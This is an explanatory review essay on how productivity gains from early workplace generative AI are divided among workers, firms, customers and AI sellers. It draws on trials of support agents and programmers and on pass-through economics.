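# Who Captures the Productivity Gains from Early Workplace Use of Generative AI

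## What does it mean to capture a productivity gain?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other content on request. Many employers began using it for office work after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists have since measured how access to these tools affects the work of customer support agents, programmers, consultants and writers. Many of their studies find a productivity gain, meaning more or better output from the same inputs, or the same output from fewer inputs. A gain on one task may not become a gain for the whole worker or firm. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (aleximas, 2026), a running review of the research, gives the example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to attend meetings and wait for code reviews.

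Capturing a productivity gain means receiving the money, time or other benefit it creates. Workers can capture it through higher pay, more free time or easier work. The firm that adopts AI can keep the gain as profit, its customers can get lower prices or better service, and the company that sells the AI collects fees. Some people may also be worse off. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists reduced employment among the possible results of higher output per worker, along with higher wages, lower prices, shorter hours and increased profit.

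### A support centre with a 15 percent gain

Suppose a support centre answers chats for other companies. It handles 200 chats an hour and charges its clients $12 for each. Each agent completes 2 chats an hour and earns $20 an hour, so the centre needs 100 agents working at a time and pays $2,000 an hour in wages. It then buys an AI assistant that suggests replies, and its agents complete 15 percent more chats, or 2.3 an hour each. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) measured an average gain of 15 percent among real support agents. The other numbers in this example are invented.

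The same 200 chats now take about 87 agent-hours and cost $1,739 in wages. The centre saves $261 an hour and needs about 13 fewer agent-hours.

Nothing so far determines who gets the $261. Suppose the AI seller charges $60. The centre gives its remaining agents a 2 percent raise, to $20.40 an hour, which costs it $35. It cuts its price by 50 cents a chat, which saves its clients $100, and keeps the other $66 as profit. An agent who still has a full schedule is 2 percent better off, but agents as a group are worse off because their total wages have fallen 11 percent, from $2,000 to $1,774. A study that follows only the agents who stay will find the 2 percent gain and miss the fall in total wages.

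The split changes if the centre keeps all 100 agent-hours and sells more chats. The table is based on an AI fee of 30 cents a chat and no change in the centre's other costs.

| Per hour of operation | Before AI | After AI, same output | After AI, more output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 200 | 200 | 230 |
| Agent-hours | 100 | 87 | 100 |
| Revenue | $2,400 | $2,300 | $2,645 |
| Wages | $2,000 | $1,774 | $2,040 |
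| AI fee | $0 | $60 | $69 |
| Left for profit and other costs | $400 | $466 | $536 |

With more output, nobody loses hours, total wages rise by $40, and the centre's extra profit is $136 instead of $66. But clients would have to respond strongly to lower prices, buying 15 percent more chats after a price cut of about 4 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* similarly notes that a firm that keeps raising productivity while demand for its products barely grows may end up cutting its headcount.

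In another version, the agents keep completing 2 chats an hour and take the saved minutes as slack, so a manager would notice no change. Together they gain about 13 hours of slack, worth $261 at their wage. The centre's books show the same wages and revenue, plus a new $60 bill.

### The accounting identity

Economists have a general way to do this bookkeeping. Every dollar that a firm takes in goes out again to somebody, provided that profit counts as a payment to the owners. Lieberman, Garcia-Castro and Balasubramanian (2017), in *Measuring Value Creation and Appropriation in Firms*, write this as

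pY = wL + rK + mM

Here p is the price of the product and Y the quantity sold. Workers supply L units of labour at wage w, owners supply K units of capital at rate of return r, and outside suppliers sell the firm M units of materials and services at price m.

Now let everything change a little. Revenue growth is the growth of p plus the growth of Y. On the other side, each input adds the growth of its price and the growth of its quantity, weighted by its share of revenue. Put all the quantities on one side and all the prices on the other. The quantity side is output growth minus share-weighted input growth, which economists call growth in total factor productivity, or TFP: the output growth that growth in labour, capital and purchased inputs does not explain. The price side then gives the identity that Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs,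 and Prices*, apply to whole US industries:

Δln p = sₗ Δln w + sₖ Δln r + sₘ Δln m − Δln TFP

Δln stands for a growth rate and each s for an input's share of the total. The growth of the output price equals the share-weighted growth of input prices minus TFP growth. If TFP rises by 5 percent, buyers pay less, or workers, owners and suppliers earn more per unit of what they provide, or both, and these gains add up to 5 percent.

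The rule holds for the support centre. AI is a purchased input that the centre did not use before, so its $60 cost comes off first, leaving a gain of $201, or 8.4 percent of the original $2,400 in revenue. The raise is worth 1.4 percent of revenue and the extra profit 2.8 percent. The price must therefore change by 1.4 + 2.8 − 8.4 = −4.2 percent, which is the 50 cents off $12. The seller's first $60 counts as an added quantity of a new input. If the seller later doubles its fee, the extra $60 counts as a price increase, and clients, agents or owners have to give up $60 between them.

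Lieberman and colleagues used this method on seven large US airlines from 1980 to 2010. On average, 83 percent of the gain went to customers through lower fares, 7 percent to employees, 4 percent to fuel suppliers, 6 percent to other suppliers, and less than 1 percent to the providers of capital. But from 2000 to 2010, when the airlines achieved their biggest gains, fuel suppliers took about half of them as oil prices rose. Firms that come to depend on a purchased input such as AI could also lose gains to its suppliers. The comparison is imperfect, because an airline cannot switch away from fuel, while a support centre can usually switch to another AI seller.

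The US economy as a whole divided its gains quite differently. *Generation and Distribution of Total Factor Productivity Gains in US Industries* (Boussemart, Leleu and Mensah, 2014) covers 63 industries from 1987 to 2011 and attributes 51 percent of the accumulated surplus to employees' pay and 38 percent to firms' profitability, while customers became worse off. Top earners received nearly all of the employees' share. So there is no standard split to apply to AI, and "employees" may be too broad a category to be very useful.

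The identity holds by construction, so it describes how a gain is divided but doesn't explain why. Lieberman and colleagues call their results purely descriptive. The identity also misses gains that the accounts don't record. If agents take the gain as slack and the firm still logs 100 agent-hours, measured productivity does not rise. It also does not rise when service improves at an unchanged price, unless statisticians adjust for quality.

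### What decides the split

Competition among sellers largely determines how much of a gain reaches customers. Pass-through is the share of a gain that reaches another party, in this case customers, through prices. The support centre's clients received $100 of the $261 saved on wages, a pass-through of 38 percent. The same $100 was 60 percent of the fall in the centre's total costs, which also takes into account the AI fee and the raise. Published figures also use different denominators, so comparing them requires checking which one each uses.

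Who captures a productivity gain depends heavily on whether one firm's costs fall or the whole industry's do. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, explains that in a perfectly competitive market, a firm whose costs alone fall has no reason to cut its price, because it already sells all it wants at the market price. It keeps the savings. When costs fall across the industry, rivals expand and the price drops. Early adopters of AI may therefore keep gains that customers will receive once the tool is common, which is one reason to be careful about projecting from the first few years.

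Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, give the formulas. They analyse a small tax, but a cost saving works like a tax in reverse. Under perfect competition the pass-through rate is

ρ = 1 / (1 + εD/εS)

where εD and εS measure how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. If buyers respond half as strongly as sellers, ρ is two thirds, and customers get two dollars of benefit for every dollar that producers get. A monopolist does better. It gains the full saving on everything it already sells, and customers gain ρ on top of that, because the lower price also expands sales that the monopoly had held back. With a straight-line demand curve and constant unit costs ρ is one half, so customers get 50 cents for each dollar of extra profit. Market power shrinks the customers' part in this case without removing it. RBB Economics stresses how far the rate can vary with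 the shape of demand, even at the extremes of monopoly and perfect competition, and found few empirical studies linking it to market structure.

Customers' total gain is called consumer surplus, the amount a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. A client that would have paid up to $15 for a chat has a surplus of $3 at the old price of $12 and $3.50 at the new price of $11.50. A client that buys only because the price fell gains between nothing and 50 cents. Since the clients are businesses, the people typing into the chat window see lower prices only if the clients pass on the saving. If each stage passes on 60 percent of the saving it receives, 36 percent of the original saving reaches those people.

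The same principle applies to the AI seller's market power. If many sellers offer similar assistants, the fee should fall towards the cost of running them. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a single seller instead and finds a smaller surplus than under competition, because the monopolist supplies less and takes part of the surplus as profit.

Inside the firm, the division of the gain depends on what workers could do if the employer refused to share it. In a textbook competitive labour market, the employer doesn't have to share anything. Agents earn $20 because other employers pay $20, and a centre that becomes more productive can keep hiring at that wage. Their pay rises when AI raises demand for such workers generally, or when they have some bargaining power with their own employer. The second case is rent sharing, in which employers pay workers part of the firm's extra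 profit.

Among these sources, the best measurement of how firms and workers share a gain comes from patents. In *Who Profits from Patents?*, Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2019) compared US firms whose first patent application was initially approved with similar firms whose application was initially rejected, using tax records to track workers' pay. A valuable patent raised the firm's surplus, meaning wages plus operating earnings, by about $12,400 per employee a year. Workers captured roughly 30 cents of each dollar. Those who had been at the firm since the year of application captured about 61 cents, while the researchers detected no effect on the pay of new hires. They explain that losing an experienced employee cost these firms about as much as a new hire earns in a year, so the firms paid more to keep experienced staff.

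Thirty cents is probably too high an estimate for AI. A patent gives one firm a legal monopoly and so a lasting rent to share with its workers, whereas rivals can buy the same AI assistant. If the assistant also lets newcomers perform like experienced agents, it costs less to replace the experienced agents, which weakens their claim to a share. Boussemart and colleagues found no sign of rent sharing at the industry level, where employees' pay moved independently of their own industry's productivity gains. This is compatible with the patent result, because a windfall at one firm can raise pay there while the wider labour market sets wages across an industry.

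Bargaining can also take place before any profit appears. Coff (1999), in *When Competitive Advantage Doesn't Lead to Performance*, asked whether insiders might take a firm's extra earnings before those earnings show up in its performance figures. According to Lieberman and colleagues' summary of Coff, employees are in a position to do this when they can act together, hold key information, are costly to replace and lose little by leaving.

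People can use a chatbot at their desks without telling anyone, so what an employer knows about the gain may matter more with generative AI than with most workplace technology. An employer can hardly demand a share of saved time it does not know about. Support centre software logs each chat, which makes saved time hard to hide. Someone who drafts a weekly report in two hours instead of four can hide it more easily. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed Korean workers and found almost no correlation between the time they saved with AI and changes in their output. It concluded that workers mostly take the gain as leisure on the job, but the survey does not establish how much their managers knew.

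### How researchers look for the gain

A randomised trial assigns access to AI by chance, so later differences between the groups can be attributed to that access. This is the most reliable way to learn whether the tool works, but most workplace trials record only speed, quantity and quality. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang had 444 professionals write press releases with or without ChatGPT. Their experiment had no employer profits or customer bills to measure. Ruan (2026) says in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that neither this experiment nor the customer support study identifies how the surplus divides between workers, firms and consumers.

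One exception is *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which reports randomised experiments that measured sales on a large online retail platform. The gains came mainly from a higher share of visitors buying something, which suggests that shoppers found what they wanted more easily. The experiments therefore give evidence of the firm's gain and indirect evidence of the customers'. Another exception is a trial, which aleximas summarises, that gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser and tracked revenue and profit. The worker and the owner are the same person in that trial, so the question of how they share the gain does not arise.

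In a staggered rollout, a firm introduces the tool to different workers at different dates, and researchers compare those who have it with those still waiting. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 support agents this way. The method uses real work over months, but the comparison can mislead if managers give the tool first to teams that were already improving. It is also limited to what the firm records. In this study, the records covered chats in detail, but the researchers write that they could not observe wages, overall labour demand or the skill mix of the people the firm hired.

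Difference-in-differences compares the change in an outcome for a group that got AI with the change for a group that did not. If pay rose by 5 percent at adopting firms and by 4 percent elsewhere, the estimated effect is 1 percentage point, assuming pay would otherwise have risen equally in both groups. Researchers can apply the method to any recorded outcome. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to Danish administrative data on 25,000 workers, so they could study earnings and hours directly. Highfill and Samuels applied the method to industries, for which the national accounts contain prices and cost shares, but they say their results do not establish causality.

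Comparisons of this kind detect only differences between the groups. If AI raises or lowers pay for all support agents, including those at firms that never bought it, the comparison misses the effect. It also misses a price cut that reaches every customer. Yet competition would be expected to spread a gain through these market-wide changes.

Surveys can measure things that firms do not record. Suh and Oh asked 5,512 workers how AI had changed the weekly time they spent on each of their main tasks. They also asked workers to rate their current output against a pre-AI level of 100, which helped distinguish people who produced more from people who worked less. But people judge their own speed badly. In one trial in aleximas's review, experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Surveys of executives can add information about revenue and hiring plans,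 but those answers may be unreliable too.

All these methods cover the AI seller worse than any other recipient. Its fee appears in its own accounts and the adopting firm's, but researchers who study workers seldom have access to either. Even the US national accounts do not yet list these fees separately. Highfill and Samuels say that the data economists most need next are measures of each industry's spending on AI and of the price of that AI at constant quality.

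## Who gained when customer support agents were given AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the 15 percent gain in the support-centre example by following 5,172 agents. The agents answered technical questions by chat for a large company that sells business software to small US firms. Nine in ten worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. The average chat lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what had gone wrong.

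The company introduced an AI assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT. It ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. A separate AI company had trained the model further on past support chats, labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long that took. This training gave extra weight to chats by the best agents. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and the agent could send, edit or ignore each suggested reply.

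Agents got access at different times because the software company had a limited budget and only two people ran the training sessions. The share of a typical team with the assistant rose from about 5 percent in October 2020 to about 70 percent by January 2021. Managers chose who went first, and the agents who got access had already been resolving 2.0 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. The researchers therefore compared each agent with their own earlier record, allowing for the month and the agent's experience. As a check, they replaced each agent's start date with the date the assistant first reached the agent's team. This produced a larger estimated gain, so managers' choice of individual agents probably does not explain the result.

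On average, the AI assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 0.30, or 15 percent of the pre-AI average of 1.97. In the 2023 draft of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 14 percent because they divided almost the same increase by an average of 2.12. Chats became 3.7 minutes (8.5 percent) shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems they solved barely changed from 82 percent.

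### Weaker and newer agents gained most

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they got the AI assistant. With it, the bottom fifth resolved 36 percent more issues an hour, while the top fifth showed no significant change. Gains also depended on experience, separately from skill. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues an hour, while those with more than a year in the job showed no measurable gain. New agents who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

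Economists call it skill compression when the gap between weaker and stronger workers narrows. Some narrowing would appear even if the tool were useless, because agents who have just had a few bad months tend to recover and those who have had a few good ones tend to slip. But that is unlikely to explain the result, because the strongest third of agents kept improving after the rollout.

With the AI assistant, the best agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customer satisfaction scores fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the assistant distracted them, or that they accepted an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

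A randomised trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, found a similar pattern but a much smaller average gain. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. Access made chats only 1.1 percent shorter. Agents used the suggestions in about a fifth of chats, but the researchers estimate that even full use would have shortened chats by only about 4 percent. Average customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and customers came back with the same problem as often as before. The assistant did not change Alibaba's rules limiting what agents could offer customers.

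Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the weakest fifth of Alibaba's agents and fell by 0.28 for the strongest fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often. The 0.81 is probably too high, because it almost equals the raw improvement among weak agents who had the assistant (from 2.18 to 2.98), and some of them would have recovered anyway. Ni and colleagues found that using the assistant led the strongest agents to spend more time in other customers' chats and reply more slowly. This is a second possible reason for the loss of quality at the software company, where agents also handled several chats at once.

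### Did the assistant spread the best agents' habits?

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think the assistant passed on the best agents' habits to everyone else. For example, good agents tend to ask more questions before they propose a fix. Such habits are hard to write down as rules, but a language model can learn them from chat records.

Agents who followed more of the AI's suggestions gained more. The fifth of agents who followed the fewest in their first month became 10 percent more productive, compared with almost 25 percent for the fifth who followed the most. This may be because the suggestions worked, or because the agents who followed them had the most to gain.

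Weak and strong agents also wrote more alike with the assistant. The researchers scored the similarity of their chats on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, and the score rose from 0.55 to 0.61. Weak agents changed their wording more than strong ones did. An assistant that only saved typing would not have had this effect, though a change in customers' questions could have contributed.

Outages provide better evidence that agents learned from the assistant. When it failed for minutes or hours, agents still finished chats 15 to 25 percent faster than before they had ever used it, whereas agents who had only been relaying its suggestions should have gone back to their old speed. The benefit was small when an outage came one month after adoption and larger after three months, and it appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely. Outages were rare, so these estimates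 are noisy, and the chats during them may have been unusual. If the learning is real, it affects who captures the gain, because agents can take their skills to another employer but not the assistant.

The assistant also helped most with the problems agents knew least about. It shortened chats about moderately rare problems by 14 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the most common ones, which even new agents could usually handle.

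### What the agents received

The researchers had no wage data, so they relied on managers for information about pay. Agents received an hourly wage plus bonuses, which managers estimated at 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay. Managers thought bonuses might have risen, because bonuses depended on measures such as chat length. They also said companies commonly raise the targets when too many agents meet them. After such an increase, an agent would need the assistant to earn the same bonus as before.

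The 2023 draft described bonuses that depended on an agent's performance relative to other agents. Under that scheme, weaker agents who catch up take bonus money from stronger ones, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warned that the best agents might lose pay. The later version describes bonuses for hitting specific targets, which would let everyone gain until the targets rose.

Agents did get a more pleasant job. They regularly face verbal abuse, but customers' messages became more positive by 0.18 points on a scale from −1 to 1, a large change equal to half a standard deviation. Among agents with under six months in the job, attrition fell by about 10 percentage points from 25 percent. The attrition estimate is weaker than the productivity result because an agent leaves only once, so there is no earlier record for the same agent to compare with. The company may also have given the assistant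 to people it expected to stay.

### Should agents be paid for training the tool?

The best agents contributed many of the chats that made the assistant useful, and they gained the least from it. According to the 2023 draft, top workers generally receive no pay for this contribution. It could be worth a lot, since a 15 percent gain across the 1,636 agents who got the assistant equals the work of about 245 extra agents. Nobody has estimated how much of that gain came from the top agents' chats.

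Fairness is one argument for paying the best agents for the examples they provide, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues put more weight on incentives. The best agents accepted more suggestions over time, even though the quality of their work had slipped. If they stop writing their own solutions, later versions of the assistant will have fewer good examples to train on, especially for new problems. This had not happened during the study. Agents who received later versions gained as much in their first month as those who received earlier ones.

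An employer could reply that it already pays agents to write the chats. Setting a fair price would also be hard because training mixes thousands of conversations. A flat payment per chat would reward volume over originality. Agents have little bargaining power once their chats are recorded, since the company can keep using the chats after the agents leave.

Agents would therefore do better to negotiate before they share their knowledge. One manager told the researchers that some contact centres already ask skilled agents to review AI suggestions and write better ones. Training the tool is then a recognised task that an employer could pay for, but the researchers do not report whether these agents earn more.

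### What customers and the company received

Customers saved about 3.7 minutes a chat, which would add up to about 74,000 hours over the 1.2 million chats by agents with the assistant. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6 percent of chats, which suggests that customers had more confidence in the agents. Yet in surveys after the chats, customers were no more willing to recommend the agent than before. The study did not measure how long customers waited for a chat to begin or whether the company changed its prices.

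Brynjolfsson and colleagues also did not measure the company's labour cost per issue, which would require pay data. They estimate that the company could handle the same number of issues with 12 percent fewer worker-hours, close to the 13 percent in the support-centre example. If hourly pay stayed the same, labour cost per issue would fall by about 13 percent. If bonuses made up 30 percent of pay and rose in line with output, hourly pay would increase by 4.5 percent and labour cost per issue would fall by only 9 percent. Once managers raised the bonus targets by 15 percent, pay would return to its old level and the company would get the full 13 percent saving.

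Some of the agents worked for outsourcing firms, which may also have captured part of the gains. An outsourcer that charges by the hour passes the saving straight to its client, while one that charges by the resolved chat keeps it until the contract comes up for renewal. The study doesn't include these contracts or the price of the assistant. Lower attrition should also have saved money, since losing a US agent costs $10,000 to $20,000 by industry estimates.

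### When AI answers the customer

In the summer of 2024, Alibaba began testing an AI system that talks to customers while a worker supervises. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 17-day randomised trial with 647 workers. Only 5.8 percent of chats were standard enough for the AI to handle. These became about a sixth shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Workers with the system had more attention to give to their other chats, and ratings for those rose by 0.09 points. Across all chats, average length fell by about 3 percent and ratings did not change significantly.

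The AI took on 11,069 chats, and Wang and colleagues compared them with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

| How the AI's chat went | Share of its chats | Change in rating | Change in repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished it alone | 35% | −0.86 | None detected |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the AI, and a worker took over | 44% | None detected | None detected |
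| Software flagged an unhappy customer, and a worker took over | 9% | −0.93 | +6 percentage points |
| Worker took over without waiting for a flag | 12% | −0.52 | −3 percentage points (weak evidence) |

Customers gave the AI lower ratings even when it finished the job and they had no more need to come back. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how it communicated. Workers who took over from the AI after a customer became unhappy made less effort than in other takeovers, perhaps because they saw little chance of rescuing the chat. Part of the 0.93-point drop must be due to differences between the customers, though, because the comparison group included many who never became unhappy.

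The trial also provides rare information about pay. Alibaba's support workers are gig workers who earn a set amount per chat. Alibaba paid them for eligible chats whether the AI or a person handled them, so when the AI finished a chat alone, the worker earned the same amount for much less work. Alibaba could take that gain by lowering the rate, and the researchers do not report what it did after the trial.

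### How companies use AI in support now

The finding that weaker agents gain most still applies where people answer customers with an AI assistant, but many companies now also use AI to answer customers directly. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes a company that does both. A L’Oréal adviser who once needed 10 minutes and about 15 screens to issue a discount code now types a prompt, while shoppers at two of its brands can track orders and get answers from AI. Vagaro, which sells booking software to salons, reported that AI resolves 44 percent of its incoming requests automatically, according to the trade publication CMSWire. These are company figures without a control group, but Vagaro's share is far above the 5.8 percent of chats that Alibaba considered suitable for AI in 2024.

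This change could weaken the advantage for beginners. If AI takes the routine requests, human agents are left with harder problems and angrier customers, and new agents lose the easy chats they used to learn from. Neither assistant trial tested this division of work. Customers may limit how much service companies hand over to AI. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner (2026), 87 percent said that companies using generative AI for service must let them reach a person.

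So far, most companies have not cut staff because of AI. In October 2025, 20 percent of the 321 service leaders whom Gartner (2025) surveyed had done so, while 55 percent reported stable staffing and more customers. Gibson (2026), in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*, reports that in a Gartner survey of 275 leaders a year later, 21 percent had cut agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7 percent over 18 months. Averaged across all the surveyed organisations, with each counted equally, that is a cut of about 3.5 percent. Seven percent had rehired people after earlier cuts.

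Employers can also cut their wage bill without dismissing anyone. In the survey that Gibson describes, 45 percent of leaders reported a hiring freeze, and Gartner (2026) found that 63 percent were letting frontline headcount shrink as people left. Because turnover in the industry is so high, this can lower employment quickly while the agents who stay notice little change.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call-centre headcount 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, after eight straight quarters of year-on-year decline. The timing fits the spread of AI chatbots, but headcount data alone cannot separate AI's effect from other causes. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment has stalled or fallen while other white-collar work has kept growing. Only 10.8 percent of call-centre workers who change jobs move into technical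 support, customer success, software or data, where their median pay rises by 7 to 13 percent. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

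## Who gained when programmers were given AI?

A resolved support chat is a finished service, but a programmer's code goes through several more steps before anyone can use it. Developers save small changes as commits and bundle them into a pull request, a request for colleagues to review the code. After approval, the team merges the code into its main version and later ships it to users in a release. Many teams do this on GitHub, an online platform that records each step, so researchers can easily count the activity. However, a productivity gain at one step can shrink before the next.

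In a test of 95 developers reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), those with GitHub Copilot finished writing a simple web server 55.8 percent faster. Copilot was then an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines of code as the developer typed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, notes that this result became the most-repeated productivity figure in the work it covers. The same tool had about half the effect in ordinary jobs at three companies.

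### Autocomplete at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the trials to decide how widely to adopt GitHub Copilot. Two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

| Company | Developers | Trial period | Who got early access | Change in weekly pull requests (standard error) |
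|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | A random half | +27% (13) |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | A random 61% | +18% (19) |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | Teams in random order | +54% (43) |
| Combined | 4,867 after exclusions | | | +26% (10) |

The combined estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 percent, and only Microsoft's result is statistically significant on its own. The researchers left out a second Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after a layoff affecting 42 percent of the participants. Including that trial lowers the combined gain to 21 percent.

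These figures apply to developers who took up Copilot, and many with access never tried it. At Microsoft, 8.5 percent signed up in the first two weeks. Over the first 29 weeks, access raised pull requests by 3.9 percent, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The estimates imply that uptake averaged about 18 percent over those weeks, and dividing 3.9 by 0.18 gives about 22 percent more pull requests per user. The 27 percent in the table is higher because it gives more weight to months when uptake differed most between the groups. An employer that bought a licence for every developer would have been paying for the 3.9 percent increase.

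Microsoft also supplied data on tenure and rank. Developers with below-median tenure completed 39 percent more pull requests with Copilot, compared with 13 percent more for those who had been there longer. Junior developers gained 40 percent and senior developers 7 percent. This looks like the skill compression among support agents, but neither difference is statistically significant. Some of the tenure gap may come from long-serving developers who tried Copilot and stopped using it, because the estimates still count them as users.

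The trials found no consistent effect on code quality. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of pull requests, but at Accenture, developers' attempts to turn their code into a working program succeeded 17 percent less often. The trials tracked GitHub activity but not pay or sales.

### Experienced developers who slowed down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found a productivity loss with newer tools. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers, who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and use. The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on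 each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economists had predicted a cut of 39 percent, and machine-learning experts 38 percent.

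Screen recordings helped explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, checking the output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They said the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the projects, and they slowed down more on tasks they knew well. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount, so inexperience with it probably doesn't explain the result.

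An employer paying by the hour would have paid 19 percent more for each task, plus the price of the tool. The developers may still have gained something, because some said working with AI took less effort. Becker and colleagues consider it unclear whether developers traded speed for ease. They also warn against generalising the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could save a lot of time.

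### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025. By then, more developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can plan a task, edit files and run tests from a written instruction. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new developers took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

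The researchers think the true time saving was larger, because the trial missed many of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. More developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those surveyed, 30 to 50 percent kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Developers who used agents also found it hard to report their hours, since they often worked on something else while the agent ran.

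Turning down paid work suggests that developers value the tools for themselves. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. Speed can rise much more than value because AI makes it quick to build things that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, such as a data dashboard.

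The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of what the tools are worth, partly because employers rather than employees capture the value of the extra work. But respondents would have no reason to give up pay unless they gained something themselves. They may want easier work or fear falling behind colleagues. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

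METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two AI models with each other so that nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour Opus 4.6 result in 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, but it suggests that results from early 2026 may already understate what agents can do on similar work.

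### What agents changed at work

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) has some of the best company data on agents. It follows 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 through a service that combines records of coding, project tasks and meetings. It uses difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. Coding assistants that suggest code or answer questions raised pull requests by a statistically insignificant 5 percent. Agents raised lines of code by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent.

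After firms adopted agents, the number of project tasks they completed and put into use did not clearly rise, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. A gain could have been hidden if tasks had grown larger, but the researchers found no change in how long the average task should take an engineer. They also could not detect a change in employment. The firms were getting more code without much more finished software or a clearly smaller workforce, so a large early profit from agents is unlikely.

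Individual adopters show much larger increases in code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026. Autocomplete raised their commits by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding unattended agents brought it to 180 percent. The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI may be using it privately.

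The gap between 20 and 180 percent has several likely causes. Chen and Stratton average over everyone at an adopting firm, including people who ignore the agents, whereas Demirer and colleagues follow people who chose to use them and count commits the agents wrote. People might also adopt a tool just before a burst of coding, which would inflate the estimates. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI, but their estimates may still be too high for company employees. They estimate 40 percent for autocomplete, compared with 14 percent (standard error 10) in the randomised company trials.

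More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude and also uses it to develop new models, so it can keep the gain without paying another company for the tool. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at this, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, with different analyses giving 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

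### Do senior developers now gain more than juniors?

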